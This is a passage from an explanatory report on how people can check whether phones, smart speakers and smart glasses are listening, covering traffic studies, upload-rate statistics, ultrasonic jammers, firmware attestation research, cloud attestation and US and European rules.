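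None of the apps appeared to upload audio, but the researchers found 21 cases of apps sending images or video and judged 12 to be leaks. The food delivery app GoPuff, for example, recorded its own screen as soon as the user opened it and sent the video to an analytics company. Android did not require permission for this. GoPuff removed the recording software after the researchers reported it.

The test could easily have missed an app that eavesdropped. Each run lasted 16 minutes at most, and the researchers did not examine what apps did in the background. Random taps could not get past a login screen. The search could not detect uncompressed audio, which lacks an identifying header, and it would have missed transcripts. The researchers also inspected data transfers of 100 kilobytes or more by hand and found no additional recordings, but an hour's transcript would be smaller than that.

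The test is evidence against the idea that many apps routinely upload recordings, but it provides little evidence about apps that send text. It also dates from 2018 and used phones running Android 4.4 and 6.

A popular argument against eavesdropping also ignores transcripts, which use far less data than audio. Muir writes in *No, your phone isn't listening to you* that continuous audio would use about 5 gigabytes a month and that someone would have noticed the traffic. The figure is reasonable, because 16 kilobits a second for 30 days comes to 5.2 gigabytes. But transcripts of four hours of talk a day would use only about 6.5 megabytes a month.

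Muir also argues that advertisers already know so much about people's movements, interests and purchases that they don't need to overhear them, and that people remember the one ad that matched a conversation but forget the many that didn't. In *Is my phone listening to me?*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees with experts that there is no evidence of advertisers secretly listening through phones. It attributes most unexpected ads to data brokers and web tracking.

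Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing company, sold a service called "Active Listening" that it said used artificial intelligence to target local ads based on conversations captured by people's smart devices. In May 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced that Cox and two smaller firms would pay $930,000 to settle allegations that they had deceived their customers. According to the agency, the service did not listen to anyone and instead resold email lists from data brokers (Quartz, 2026). The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the agency finalized the settlement in August and that the money should partly repay businesses that bought the service.

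The agency's findings in the Cox case remove a prominent piece of evidence for eavesdropping, but they concern one product and do not show what other companies' apps do. Some apps have used the microphone for advertising in a different way. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for ultrasonic beacons, sounds too high for people to hear that helped companies track what users watched and where they went. An app that recognizes a beacon only has to send a short code.

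Someone who installs spyware on a phone can use it to eavesdrop, which is a much more concrete threat to the phone's owner than an advertiser listening in. *Thwart Me If You Can* examined Android stalkerware, apps that people use to secretly monitor a partner or someone else, and found that about a quarter of the samples recorded audio through the microphone.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an owner monitors a speaker for n hours when it should upload nothing, and sees no uploads. The speaker could still occasionally upload when it shouldn't, but the owner can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on how often.

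Let r be the average number of improper uploads per hour. If they happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a week-long test (168 hours) detects no uploads, the upper bound on the upload rate is 3/168, or about 0.018 an hour, which is one every 56 hours. If a 30-day test detects none, the bound is one every ten days. However long the test lasts, a result of no uploads is compatible with an average of about three in another period of the same length.

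By the same arithmetic, if the 9,100 apps in Pan's study were a random sample, finding none that uploaded audio would put the upper bound on the share of apps that do at 3/9,100, or about one in 3,000. But the researchers chose many of the apps for their camera or microphone permissions, so the bound applies only to similar apps. It also covers only behavior that the test could detect.

The bound also assumes that the owner would notice every upload. If the monitor catches a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). LeakyPick caught 93 percent in homes, which gives a bound of about 3.2/n, only slightly above 3/n. But if the speaker sends transcripts that look like routine traffic, d is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

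Tests also have to resemble ordinary use. A hundred hours of testing in an empty house provide much less evidence than a hundred hours with a family at home. Strictly speaking, the owner has to start counting test hours again after every software update.

The calculation fails if the device behaves differently under test. Such a device has one rate of uploads during tests, perhaps zero, and another in normal use. The n clean hours put an upper limit only on the rate during tests, however large n is.

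Software may be able to recognize a test from signs such as an unfamiliar network or the same word repeated every ten seconds. Pan and colleagues used real phones because some apps behave differently when they detect an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The best defense is to monitor devices in ordinary homes all the time, without playing test sounds. A speaker can't easily detect whether the router is keeping a log, so it has no separate test period to recognize. Such monitoring would still miss uploads that look like normal traffic.

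### Jamming the microphone

Someone who can't detect whether a device is listening can try to make its recording useless. The obvious way is to play loud music or white noise, but that also disturbs the people talking.

Ultrasonic jammers make noise that people cannot hear. They exploit a flaw in ordinary microphones, whose output is not exactly proportional to the incoming sound but includes a small component that depends on the square of the input, which mixes frequencies. If a jammer plays tones at 27 and 28 kilohertz, for example, the microphone produces a false tone at the difference, 1 kilohertz, in the middle of the speech range. A more complex ultrasonic signal can fill that whole range with noise.

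Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues (2018) built a jammer of this kind, called Obfuscator. They describe it in *Blackout and Obfuscator*, another version of the study of add-ons for the Google Home Mini and Echo Dot. The jammer plays ultrasound at 27 kilohertz from a glass candle holder next to the smart speaker, and the owner switches it on and off by remote control. Once the jammer is off, the smart speaker can answer immediately, whereas it would have to restart if a smart plug had cut its power. In a sample recording from an ordinary microphone, the jamming signal completely overwhelmed a conversation.

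That demonstration is the only evidence of how well the Obfuscator protects people, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues set out to learn what users thought of such devices rather than to measure how well they worked. They did find that the jammer needs a bulky horn loudspeaker and is considerably less effective with a much smaller one. They published no figures for range, for different microphones or for how much speech a listener could recover from a jammed recording.

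Other researchers have built a jammer into a bracelet, and Ramesh and colleagues say it prevents any nearby device from recording. Mitev and colleagues suggest connecting a jammer to LeakyPick, so that it could block a microphone the owner doesn't know about. The jammer would then switch on during LeakyPick's false alarms and stay off when LeakyPick missed a device sending a transcript. If LeakyPick replaced the home router, it could also drop the suspicious traffic, but the device would already have made the recording.

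People can't hear ultrasound, so they can't tell by ear whether a jammer has stopped working or points the wrong way. Saying the wake word is only a partial test of the jammer. If the speaker doesn't respond, the noise was enough to confuse the wake-word detector, but someone with a copy of the recording and time to clean it up might still make out the words. Dogs and cats can hear 27 kilohertz, which may be a problem in some homes.

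## Can a device prove what its firmware is doing?

A device can prove which firmware it has loaded, but that proof doesn't show what the firmware is doing with the microphone. In this method, called attestation, a chip signs a statement identifying the device's software. Attestation could fill a gap in outside monitoring, because a radio probe or router log can't identify which program is using the microphone or uploading data. Software mutes, software-controlled lights and wake-word detectors all depend on that program.

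### One exchange with a smart speaker

Suppose an owner wants to check a speaker's firmware with a phone app. The exchange follows the pattern that *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes: a challenge, a measurement, a reply and a check.

At the factory, the maker stores a private key in the chip, where ordinary programs can't read it, and certifies the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the chip can produce them.

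When the speaker starts, a small program that nobody can rewrite runs first. Before it starts the next program, it computes that program's hash, a number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the program changes. Each program measures the next in the same way, and the chip adds every hash to a running total:

new total = H(old total, hash of the next program)

H is the hash function. A program that loads late can add to the total but can't erase the programs before it. Suppose the total is 7c1e once the speaker has loaded its operating system and voice assistant. (Real values are much longer.)

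The app now picks a random number, say 93a0, and sends it to the speaker as a challenge. The chip signs the pair (93a0, 7c1e), and the speaker sends back the signed pair. The app checks that the signature comes from a certified chip, that the reply contains 93a0, and that 7c1e is on a list of known-good values. If malware had replaced the assistant before the speaker started, the total would be different, say b45d, and the app would reject it. Malware can't reuse last week's good reply because it contains last week's random number.

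Very small processors often skip the running total and measure their program memory when the challenge arrives. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues build on a system that computes

reply = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), program memory)

KDF combines a secret key K with the challenge to make a one-time key, and HMAC uses that key to compute a tag for the memory's contents. The app needs K to check the tag, so anyone who can check a reply can also forge one. That may be acceptable between an owner's phone and speaker, but a visitor or a testing laboratory would need the public-key version.

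Many devices already have a related protection called secure boot. *SeCloak* (Lentz, Sen and colleagues, 2018) explains that the manufacturer permanently writes keys, or their hashes, into the chip, and the startup program refuses to load software without a matching signature. Secure boot keeps an intruder's firmware off the device, but it gives the owner no evidence of which approved version is running.

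### What a correct reply leaves open

A correct reply shows that a certified chip loaded the listed programs, but not that those programs are harmless. The faulty Google Home Mini of 2017 was running Google's own firmware, so it would have passed this test every time, as would the Echo in Portland.

The reply also doesn't show whether the microphone has power. A software mute is a setting that the firmware stores as data, and the measurement covers the program but not that setting. The speaker would therefore report 7c1e whether it was muted, waiting for its wake word or uploading a conversation.

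The software may also have changed since the measurement. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a running program and take control without altering the stored copy. *DB-PAISA* (Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik, 2024) excludes such attacks from its scope. Other researchers have built systems that also check the path a program takes through its code, but Bagayatkar and colleagues consider them too demanding for most cheap devices.

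A hacked speaker could also forward the challenge to a clean speaker somewhere else and return that speaker's reply. An owner's app can prevent this by storing the owner's speaker's public key on the day of purchase. A visitor's phone has no such record, and Bagayatkar and colleagues leave this attack to other defenses. A signed reply also wouldn't reveal a recorder hidden inside the case.

Attestation is most useful against a remote attacker who has replaced the firmware. It can also help discourage an honest but curious maker from adding a listening feature, but only if the maker has to publish its known-good values. The new feature would then require a new value, so outsiders could see that the firmware had changed, but not how.

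De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that even when attestation works, it detects a compromised device after the fact, when the private data has probably already leaked. Researchers have therefore tried to control or record access to the sensor itself.

### Switching a sensor off from outside Android

Several of these designs use TrustZone, a feature of ARM processors that divides a chip into a normal world, which runs the main operating system, and a secure world, which the main system can't read or change. The secure world is a trusted execution environment, and the chip can reserve memory and sensors for it.

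SeCloak uses TrustZone to switch off a phone's microphone, camera or radios even if an attacker controls Android. The user chooses the settings in an ordinary app, which passes them to a small program in TrustZone's secure world. Malware could alter the settings on the way, so the secure program takes over the screen, displays the settings it received and turns on a light that Android can't control. If the settings are right, the user presses the Home button. The hardware then blocks Android from reaching the microphone. Android also can't restart the phone while a sensor is off, because restarting would lift the block.

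This is still a software mute, but a much smaller program controls it. The secure program has just under 15,000 lines of code, compared with about 13 million in the Linux kernel, so an outsider could realistically read all of it. Lentz and colleagues did not formally prove that the program works correctly. They use "verifiably" to mean that users get an unambiguous notification of each sensor's state.

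SeCloak blocks access to a part without necessarily cutting its power. Lentz and colleagues found that blocking a part can prevent the system from putting it into a low-power state, so their app first sends Android a request to switch the part off. A probe that senses a microphone's clock might therefore still detect a signal while SeCloak is successfully blocking the microphone.

The design also needs an accurate list of the phone's hardware. If the list omits a microphone, the secure program won't block it. That would matter for a product such as Google's Nest security system, which had an undocumented microphone. Most smart speakers have no screen, so they would also need another way to confirm the settings.

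### A light that software must obey

Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani (2016), in *Viola*, enforce a rule about indicator lights:

microphone recording → light blinking

The monitor intercepts the commands that software sends to the microphone and the light. If a command would break the rule, for example by turning off the light during a recording, the monitor blocks it and restarts the device. A custom compiler translates the rule into the monitor's code, with a mathematical proof that the translation preserves the rule's meaning.

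Viola could give a phone's microphone the kind of guarantee a laptop camera gets from a light on the same power line, but its monitor is software. On the two phones tested, the monitor ran inside the Linux kernel, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could disable it. A version for a development board ran in a hypervisor beneath the operating system and could resist that attacker.

### A log that covers the whole night

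*Ditio* (Mirzamohammadi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that produces evidence someone can examine later. Its example is an owner who wants to know that a home assistant's microphone stayed off at certain times of day. A hypervisor records each command to the microphone's control registers, the memory locations through which software switches it on and off. The secure world encrypts the log and adds a tag that reveals any later change. It also numbers the log files, so an attacker can't delete one without leaving a gap.

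The owner, or an auditor the owner trusts, can then use the log to check whether the microphone was on between, say, 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The log is better evidence that the microphone stayed off than spot checks are, because it should cover every command in those eight hours. A hacked operating system can destroy or withhold the log, but it can't forge a convincing one. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues suggest discarding or returning a device that repeatedly fails to provide its logs.

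The researchers tested Ditio on a Nexus 5 phone by using its camera during a period when their policy prohibited it, and the audit tool detected the use. The phone ran a weaker version of Ditio that is reliable only if the operating system has not been compromised, because only manufacturers can program the secure parts of ordinary phones. The researchers ran the full version on a development board with a USB camera, and tested neither version on a smart speaker.

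Ditio could check whether a mute button works, but it couldn't distinguish a device that had activated by mistake from one that was waiting for its wake word as normal. The same is true of TickTock, which detects microphone clock signals.

Auditing the uploads would address that problem more directly. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues describe TLS-Rotate and Release, a system by Wilson and colleagues in which a box on the home network stores a device's encrypted traffic. The device then switches to a new encryption key and hands over the old one, so an auditor can read what it sent but can't alter later messages. An audit would expose a transcript that looked like a routine status report, unless the device had encrypted the transcript a second time. It would not reveal audio that the device had stored but not yet sent.

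### Blocking the sensor until someone approves the program

VERSA, the system in *Privacy-from-Birth*, blocks all access to a sensor by default. A trusted controller, such as the owner's phone, a home gateway or a company's server, issues a token that lets one particular program read the sensor once it has passed an attestation check. The program must run from beginning to end. If other software tries to interrupt it or read the sensor, the processor resets and erases its working memory.

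VERSA's protection depends on which controller issues the tokens. If the owner's phone does, no program can listen without the owner's approval. With the maker's server as controller, VERSA still keeps out intruders, but the maker can approve anything it likes.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues verified VERSA's hardware with a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach. They also proved that the design as a whole meets their definition of privacy. The proof does not cover physical attacks or bugs in an approved program.

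The tests used simple programs, including a motion sensor and a temperature sensor, on a processor with a tiny fraction of a smart speaker's computing power. A wake-word detector would be harder to support because it has to listen all day, whereas an approved program runs without interruption and then stops. If the detector ran in short bursts, the speaker would miss some speech during the check before each burst. That check took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds even for these small programs. A separate chip used only to listen for the wake word might avoid this problem.

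More recent designs protect the data on its way from the sensor. *Fortress* (2023) uses TrustZone to protect data that components send over I2S, a common interface for digital audio. An approved program can filter or encrypt the data before the main operating system receives it. In principle, that program could be a wake-word detector that discards everything else.

*SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) relies less on software. After startup, a switch gives a fixed circuit sole control of the sensor until the next reset. The circuit encrypts each reading, and the processor decrypts it only after confirming that it is genuine and new. Noori and Shepherd tested an accelerometer at about 19,000 readings a second, slightly more than the 16,000 samples a second typical for speech, but a microphone would need a different circuit. SensorGuard-RV protects data on its way from the sensor, but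 it doesn't attest or isolate the program that finally uses the data, so it doesn't show what that program does with it.

| System | What it guarantees if its trusted parts work | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeCloak, by Lentz and colleagues | The main operating system can't use a sensor that the user has switched off | Development board running Android 7 | About 1.1 microseconds for an intercepted command, instead of 0.1 to 0.3; no visible effect on Wi-Fi transfers |
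| Viola, by Mirzamohammadi and Amiri Sani | An indicator is on whenever the sensor records | Two phones and a development board | About 1 percent more power while recording audio |
| Ditio, by Mirzamohammadi and colleagues | A log shows later whether the sensor was on | Development board and Nexus 5 phone | Up to 17 percent more power for the phone's camera; negligible for its microphone |
| VERSA, by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues | Only an approved program can read the sensor | Small 16-bit processor | About 14 percent more logic circuits and 7 percent more registers |
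| SensorGuard-RV, by Noori and Shepherd | Other software can't read or forge a reading on its way to the processor | Programmable chip with an accelerometer | Estimated power of 368 milliwatts, up from 118 |

The overhead of most of these systems looks acceptable. SensorGuard-RV is the exception for wearables, because the extra 250 milliwatts alone would drain a one-watt-hour battery in four hours. A purpose-built chip would probably need less power than the programmable chip tested.

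TrustZone has also had flaws. Noori and Shepherd cite a 2021 vulnerability in which insecure settings on NXP's i.MX chips let ordinary software bypass TrustZone's memory protection. SeCloak's prototype used a chip from the same family. The report of the flaw doesn't show that SeCloak was vulnerable, but even a small, carefully written program can fail if the chip it runs on has the wrong settings.

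### Why an owner can't do this today

No maker appears to sell smart speakers, smart glasses or pendants that answer an attestation challenge from their owners. Bagayatkar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that manufacturers had largely ignored this research because they lack compelling incentives to add security features.

Lack of suitable hardware is only part of the explanation. Mirzamohammadi and colleagues noted in 2017 that the Google Home had a processor of a type with both TrustZone and hypervisor support. But owners can't install a system like Ditio on such a device themselves, because the maker controls those parts of the chip. Locking them keeps out both attackers and independent monitors.

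Visitors would need a different method, since they have no account or prior connection to the device. In DB-PAISA, a visitor's phone broadcasts a request over Bluetooth, and each participating device nearby replies with a signed description of its sensors and the state of its software. A protected part of the chip sends the reply, so malware elsewhere on the device can't block it. Bagayatkar and colleagues built a working prototype with an inexpensive microcontroller and an Android app.

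The visitor still has to trust the manufacturer, which writes the description and decides what it includes. A hidden recorder, or any product whose maker hasn't joined the scheme, would not reply, so an empty list on the visitor's phone would not mean that nothing in the room was listening.

### Servers that a phone can refuse

Attestation has made more progress in data centers. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones, tablets and computers. Each user's device must check a server before sending it any readable data.

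Apple adds a measurement of every server software release to a public log, and it can't quietly change or remove old entries. It also publishes the software for researchers to examine. A chip in each server attests to the software the server has loaded and to an encryption key. The user's device looks up the measurement in the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with listed software can read it. Apple could still release harmful software, but it would have to list it publicly, where researchers could find it.

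Apple designed the servers to delete a user's data after answering a request and left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use. That is much stricter than Amazon's practice of keeping transcripts of Alexa requests.

Google announced Private AI Compute, its counterpart to Apple's system, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips in a sealed environment, and the user's device connects to it using attestation and encryption. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. That review covers only the version NCC Group saw, whereas independent researchers can download and examine each new release of Apple's software.

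Neither system shows whether a device is listening. If a smart speaker falsely detected its wake word and sent the recording to a correctly attested server, every check would succeed. The protection applies only to what happens to the recording afterwards. The user also has to trust the device to carry out the check, and on an iPhone, Apple also writes the software that does this.

In 2025, several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat trusted execution environments made by Intel and AMD. The researchers connected inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory to observe or redirect the encrypted data passing between them. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign attestation replies, which would let an attacker falsely attest that a server was running particular software. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against these physical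 attacks, and the researchers did not demonstrate them on Apple's chips.

The 2025 attacks require attaching equipment to a server's memory, which the company that runs the data center can do but a remote hacker can't. Attestation is supposed to spare users from having to trust that company, so the attacks matter more for a cloud server than they would for a speaker in the owner's kitchen. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), a study of how to explain trusted execution environments to non-experts, includes one explanation claiming that "both insider and outsider threats can't compromise it", which is too strong given the 2025 attacks.

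Attestation also depends on digital signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some widely deployed cryptography, but they did not name the algorithms.

### Who reads the code behind the measurement?

A known-good value is useful only if someone has examined the program that produces it. For most smart speakers, only the maker can easily do this, so the list of good values is just the maker's own assurance about its firmware.

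Published source code helps if outsiders can connect it to the measurement, which they can do by compiling the source themselves and checking that the result has the same hash as the program on the device. The source code for Nabu Casa's Home Assistant Voice is public, so owners can at least read what the program is supposed to do. Apple publishes the source of some security components of Private Cloud Compute, but researchers have to examine much of the rest as compiled code, which is far harder to read.

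To inspect closed firmware, researchers must first obtain it, which may require breaking into the device, as with the first-generation Echo. Newer devices may encrypt their storage or block such access. Researchers who obtain the firmware must then decompile it, a slow process of reconstructing readable source code from the finished program.

AI may be making that second step much easier. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot explained that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original game.

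The same check could help with attestation. If the rebuilt source compiles to exactly the same bytes as a speaker's firmware, the compiled code also has the same hash. Researchers could then publish readable code that matches an attested hash without the maker's help. No one appears to have published a case of using AI this way on the firmware of a smart speaker, smart glasses or an AI pendant.

Even then, some of the behavior would be hard to determine. A wake-word detector is a neural network, and decompilation recovers the code that runs the network but doesn't show which sounds will activate it. Researchers would still have to test it on large amounts of speech, though this would be much faster with a copy on a computer than with a speaker in a soundproof chamber. They would also have to repeat the work for each update, and they could not inspect programs that run only on the maker's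 servers.

Code that records and uploads audio would not be suspicious in itself, because every voice assistant needs it. The researchers would have to find every condition that can trigger it, including commands from the server and settings that the maker can change remotely without replacing the firmware. Changing those settings would not change the attested value.

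## Who can check on the user's behalf, and what does the law require?

Most owners can't trace a circuit or read firmware, but laboratories, certification bodies, regulators and courts can do it for them. The US government has used outside checks since the 1980s to make sure idle telephones don't pick up conversations in secure rooms. No comparable requirement appears to exist for smart speakers, glasses or pendants. The rules for consumer devices mostly require makers to disclose a microphone or fit a light, and barely address how anyone could confirm that the microphone is off.

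| Who checks | What they can examine | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory | The circuits, radio noise and network traffic of a device bought in a shop | Encrypted firmware, the maker's servers and later production runs |
| Certification body | Design files and sample units that the maker supplies | Changes the maker introduces after certification |
| Regulator | The product and, where the law allows, internal documents | Products it has no time or legal authority to investigate |
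| Court | Documents and sworn testimony about the dispute | Anything outside the dispute, or a case that settles early |

Hamburg's data protection authority combined several of these methods when it examined the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. PPC Land (2026) describes its 53-page report of September 10, which covers a teardown, the companion app's traffic and stored data, and the glasses' legality under the EU's data protection law (GDPR). *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the inspectors also found empty database folders whose names suggested face recognition, but tests did not confirm that the glasses could recognize faces. The folders could be left over from an abandoned idea or prepared for a future feature. Inspectors could learn which from Meta's internal documents, but not from a teardown.

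Courts can order a company to hand over such documents, so the lawsuits over Meta's glasses may eventually reveal why the glasses made unprompted recordings in October 2026. Politicians usually begin with a request. *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (Dent, 2026) reported on October 30 that US senators had asked Meta how it was reducing privacy risks. Meta can answer them as briefly as it answered the press unless Congress issues a subpoena.

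### The telephone that must not listen

Even when it is on the hook, a telephone is a security risk in an office where people discuss secrets, because it contains a microphone and connects to a line that leaves the building. NTSWG's *Introduction to Telephone Security* (1990), from the working group that handles telephone security for US intelligence agencies, lists four ways to make an idle phone transmit room audio: rearranging its parts, planting a bug, sending signals down the line and changing its software. Some phones transmit room audio without any tampering because of how they are built. The only absolute protection is to keep phones out of the room, which the group considered impractical.

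The group's predecessor, whose founding members included the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, wrote the first standards in the early 1980s, according to NTSWG (2001). The limit on leakage is in the Telephone Security Group's *On-Hook Telephone Audio Security Performance Specification* (1990). Engineers play sound at an idle phone, preferably sweeping through all frequencies from 200 to 6,000 hertz, and measure the voltage that the sound produces on the wires leaving the phone. For a phone connected to an unprotected line, the limit is

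voltage on the wires ÷ sound pressure ≤ 0.5 microvolts per pascal

Conversation at 60 decibels has a sound pressure of about 0.02 pascals, for which the limit is 0.01 microvolts. A typical microphone produces around 10 millivolts per pascal, so the same conversation would produce around 200 microvolts, or 20,000 times the limit. Voltages as small as the limit are hard to measure, so engineers can test with a much louder sound, such as 100 decibels, for which the limit is 1 microvolt.

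They have to measure every wire against electrical ground and every pair of wires against each other, so a phone with four wires needs 4 + 6 = 10 measurements. The phone must pass in three conditions, which brings the total to 30: disconnected without power, disconnected with power, and connected and ready for use. They treat the whole phone as a possible microphone, including its ringer and loudspeaker.

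A phone that passes could still leak after someone alters it, so the standard also restricts the design. No software change may cause an idle phone to pass audio. The critical connections should be visible with the cover off, so that an inspector would notice an added wire. The phone must survive repeated disassembly, and an inspector must be able to verify every security function by looking or measuring.

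To get a model approved, the manufacturer submits technical data, shows that the phone conforms and gives assurances that it will keep building the phone to the approved design. Inspectors then check the phones in use. A checklist published by STIG Viewer (2017) requires voice and video phones in secure rooms to carry an intact certification seal, and requires the site to replace any phone without one. The scheme is still running. The Telephone Security Group's *Approved Equipment List* (2026) records two new approvals in May.

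### Why a smart speaker is harder to certify

The phone standard works because "on the hook" is a physical state with fixed wiring, so a test of one unit is valid for the others unless the manufacturer changes that wiring.

A smart speaker waiting for its wake word could not meet the standard, because an idle phone may start passing audio only after a manual action by its user, and a voice command doesn't count. A muted speaker could come much closer to meeting it if the mute is a circuit that software can't override. A software mute would fail because an update could restore the microphone's audio.

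The older phones send speech out as a voltage that follows the sound, but a smart speaker sends encrypted data over Wi-Fi, so engineers would also have to measure at a different point, between the microphone and the processor. Dorey found such a point on the Echo Flex's circuit board. The government had to write separate rules for newer phones, too. Instruction 5002 from CNSS, the committee responsible for the security of sensitive US government systems, covers computerized telephone systems but excludes internet technology, which Instruction 5000 covers.

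### What European rules require

The 2020 European standard ETSI EN 303 645 sets basic security requirements for connected consumer devices. It requires makers to document every external sensor, such as a microphone or camera, in a way that users can find and understand. Google left the microphone in its Nest security system out of the documentation, which the standard would have prohibited. But the standard is voluntary, and it does not require a mute button.

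The same standard makes some inspections harder by requiring makers to disable, in software, any debugging connection that someone could physically reach. This keeps out attackers, but Janak and colleagues used such a connection to examine the first Echo. Inspectors who can't get in that way need the maker's cooperation.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a binding law that entered into force on December 10, 2024, with most of its obligations applying from December 11, 2027. Makers of connected products will have to prevent unauthorized access, collect only the data the product needs, supply security updates and keep technical documentation that authorities can demand. The law classes general-purpose smart home assistants as "important" products. Makers can assess these products themselves if they fully apply recognized European standards; otherwise an outside body must assess them. Regulators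 will therefore be able to see more of a speaker's design than they can now, but the law doesn't require "mute" to disconnect the microphone.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, comes closer to addressing an off-state in its July 2021 guidelines on voice assistants. It says users should be told which state the device is in and suggests spoken confirmations, icons or lights, but a light controlled entirely by software would satisfy that advice.

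### Germany's ban on disguised devices

According to Notebookcheck, section 8 of Germany's telecommunications privacy law, the TDDDG, prohibits selling devices that look like everyday objects and are intended to film or listen to people unnoticed. Violations can lead to a fine or up to two years in prison. The Federal Network Agency enforces the ban and can take such products off the market.

In 2017 the agency used an earlier version of this rule to classify My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and an unsecured Bluetooth connection, as surveillance equipment. The agency did not have to find a recording or otherwise prove that anyone had eavesdropped on a child, because the ban concerns what a product is suited to do.

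*Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported in August that the agency has refused to treat Meta's glasses the same way because it considers their recording light noticeable. Hamburg's inspectors disagreed. They found that distance, viewing angle and ambient light limited how well people could see the light, and concluded that even a visible light doesn't tell bystanders enough. Wearers would also have to use a pictogram or tell people directly.

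Both authorities were judging the same kind of light, but the law sets no minimum for its brightness or the distance from which people must be able to see it. The telephone standard avoids such disputes by giving a limit in microvolts. A comparable rule for glasses could require, say, that nine in ten people notice the light from three meters away in daylight, which a laboratory could test.

In August 2026 the German group HateAid filed a criminal complaint with Frankfurt prosecutors against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) calls for a sales ban on the second-generation Wayfarer model. Hamburg tested the first generation, so the prosecutors can't simply adopt its measurements.

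### What American law requires

The most important US case about voice assistants concerned recordings that Amazon already had. On May 31, 2023, the Justice Department and the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and of keeping transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon disputed the accusations but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement required it to delete certain children's data and barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

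Those transcripts were on Amazon's servers, so no router log or teardown could have revealed them. The case therefore shows that a regulator can find evidence that outside testing would miss. The settlement dealt with storage and deletion, but did not require Amazon to change its microphones or mute buttons.

The *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require makers to state clearly before purchase whether a connected device contains a camera or microphone. The House passed it 415 to 9 on April 29, 2025, according to the We Vote Project, and sent it to the Senate. The bill targets products such as refrigerators and exempts those that buyers would expect to have a microphone, so it would do little for the owner of a smart speaker.

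State lawmakers have concentrated on glasses. California's Senate Bill 1130 would have required wearable recording devices sold from 2028 to have a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), covered audio as well as video, so it would have applied to AI pendants and to glasses that record only sound. It would also have banned disabling the signal and selling products meant to disable it.

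The bill defined "capture" as storing sound or video of another person or sending it to someone else, and excluded temporary processing. A pendant could therefore have listened for its wake word without showing a light. Meta's glasses would probably have needed to change, because their light stays off when an AI request results in a stored image.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, writes that Newsom accepted the need for legislation but thought this bill could cover everyday devices such as smartwatches and could duplicate existing protections. His first objection is fair, because the bill would have covered nearly anything worn on the body that can record, apart from ordinary wireless headphones and a few professional uses. The second is weaker, because existing laws punish people who record unlawfully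 but don't require the device to reveal that it is recording.

Since August 1, 2026, Louisiana has required people who use smart glasses to record or transcribe a direct conversation to notify the other participants. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 965 (HB 410)* (2026) lists exceptions for the wearer's own home, workplace and vehicle. Someone who sues must show actual damages, which a person who never learns of a recording can't do. A Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill in October that would require a visible recording indicator.

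| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US telephone standards | In use for secure rooms | A control that inspectors can check |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary | Disclosure of sensors |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force; most duties start in December 2027 | Security controls and documentation that authorities can check, but no specific off-state |
| European voice assistant guidelines | Not binding | Disclosure of the device's current state |
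| Germany's section 8 | In force | No disguised device for secret recording |
| Amazon settlement | Agreed in 2023 | Deletion, and limits on use of data |
| Federal smart devices bill | Passed the House in 2025 | Disclosure before purchase |
| California SB 1130 | Vetoed | A control: a recording signal |
| Louisiana Act 965 | In force | Disclosure by the wearer |
| Pennsylvania HB 2603 | Advanced by a House committee | A control: a visible recording signal |

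Only the telephone standards require a control designed for outsiders to check. California's bill would have let bystanders judge whether a light was visible, but not whether the glasses could record without it.

### Should inspection be mandatory?

Technology companies argue that lawmakers should punish misuse instead of regulating particular devices. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, opposed the California bill on these grounds. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) makes a similar argument and favors a comprehensive federal privacy law over technology-specific restrictions. A general law would also cover future products. But it only helps people who find out that a device recorded them, which inspection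 is meant to make possible.

Small companies have a stronger case than large ones for objecting to the cost of testing. If testing one model cost $500,000, which is probably far too high for a mute circuit, it would add about seven cents to each of the seven million pairs of Meta's glasses sold last year. It would add $50 to each pendant from a start-up that sells 10,000. A government could reduce that burden by exempting small production runs or by testing a standard circuit that any maker could use.

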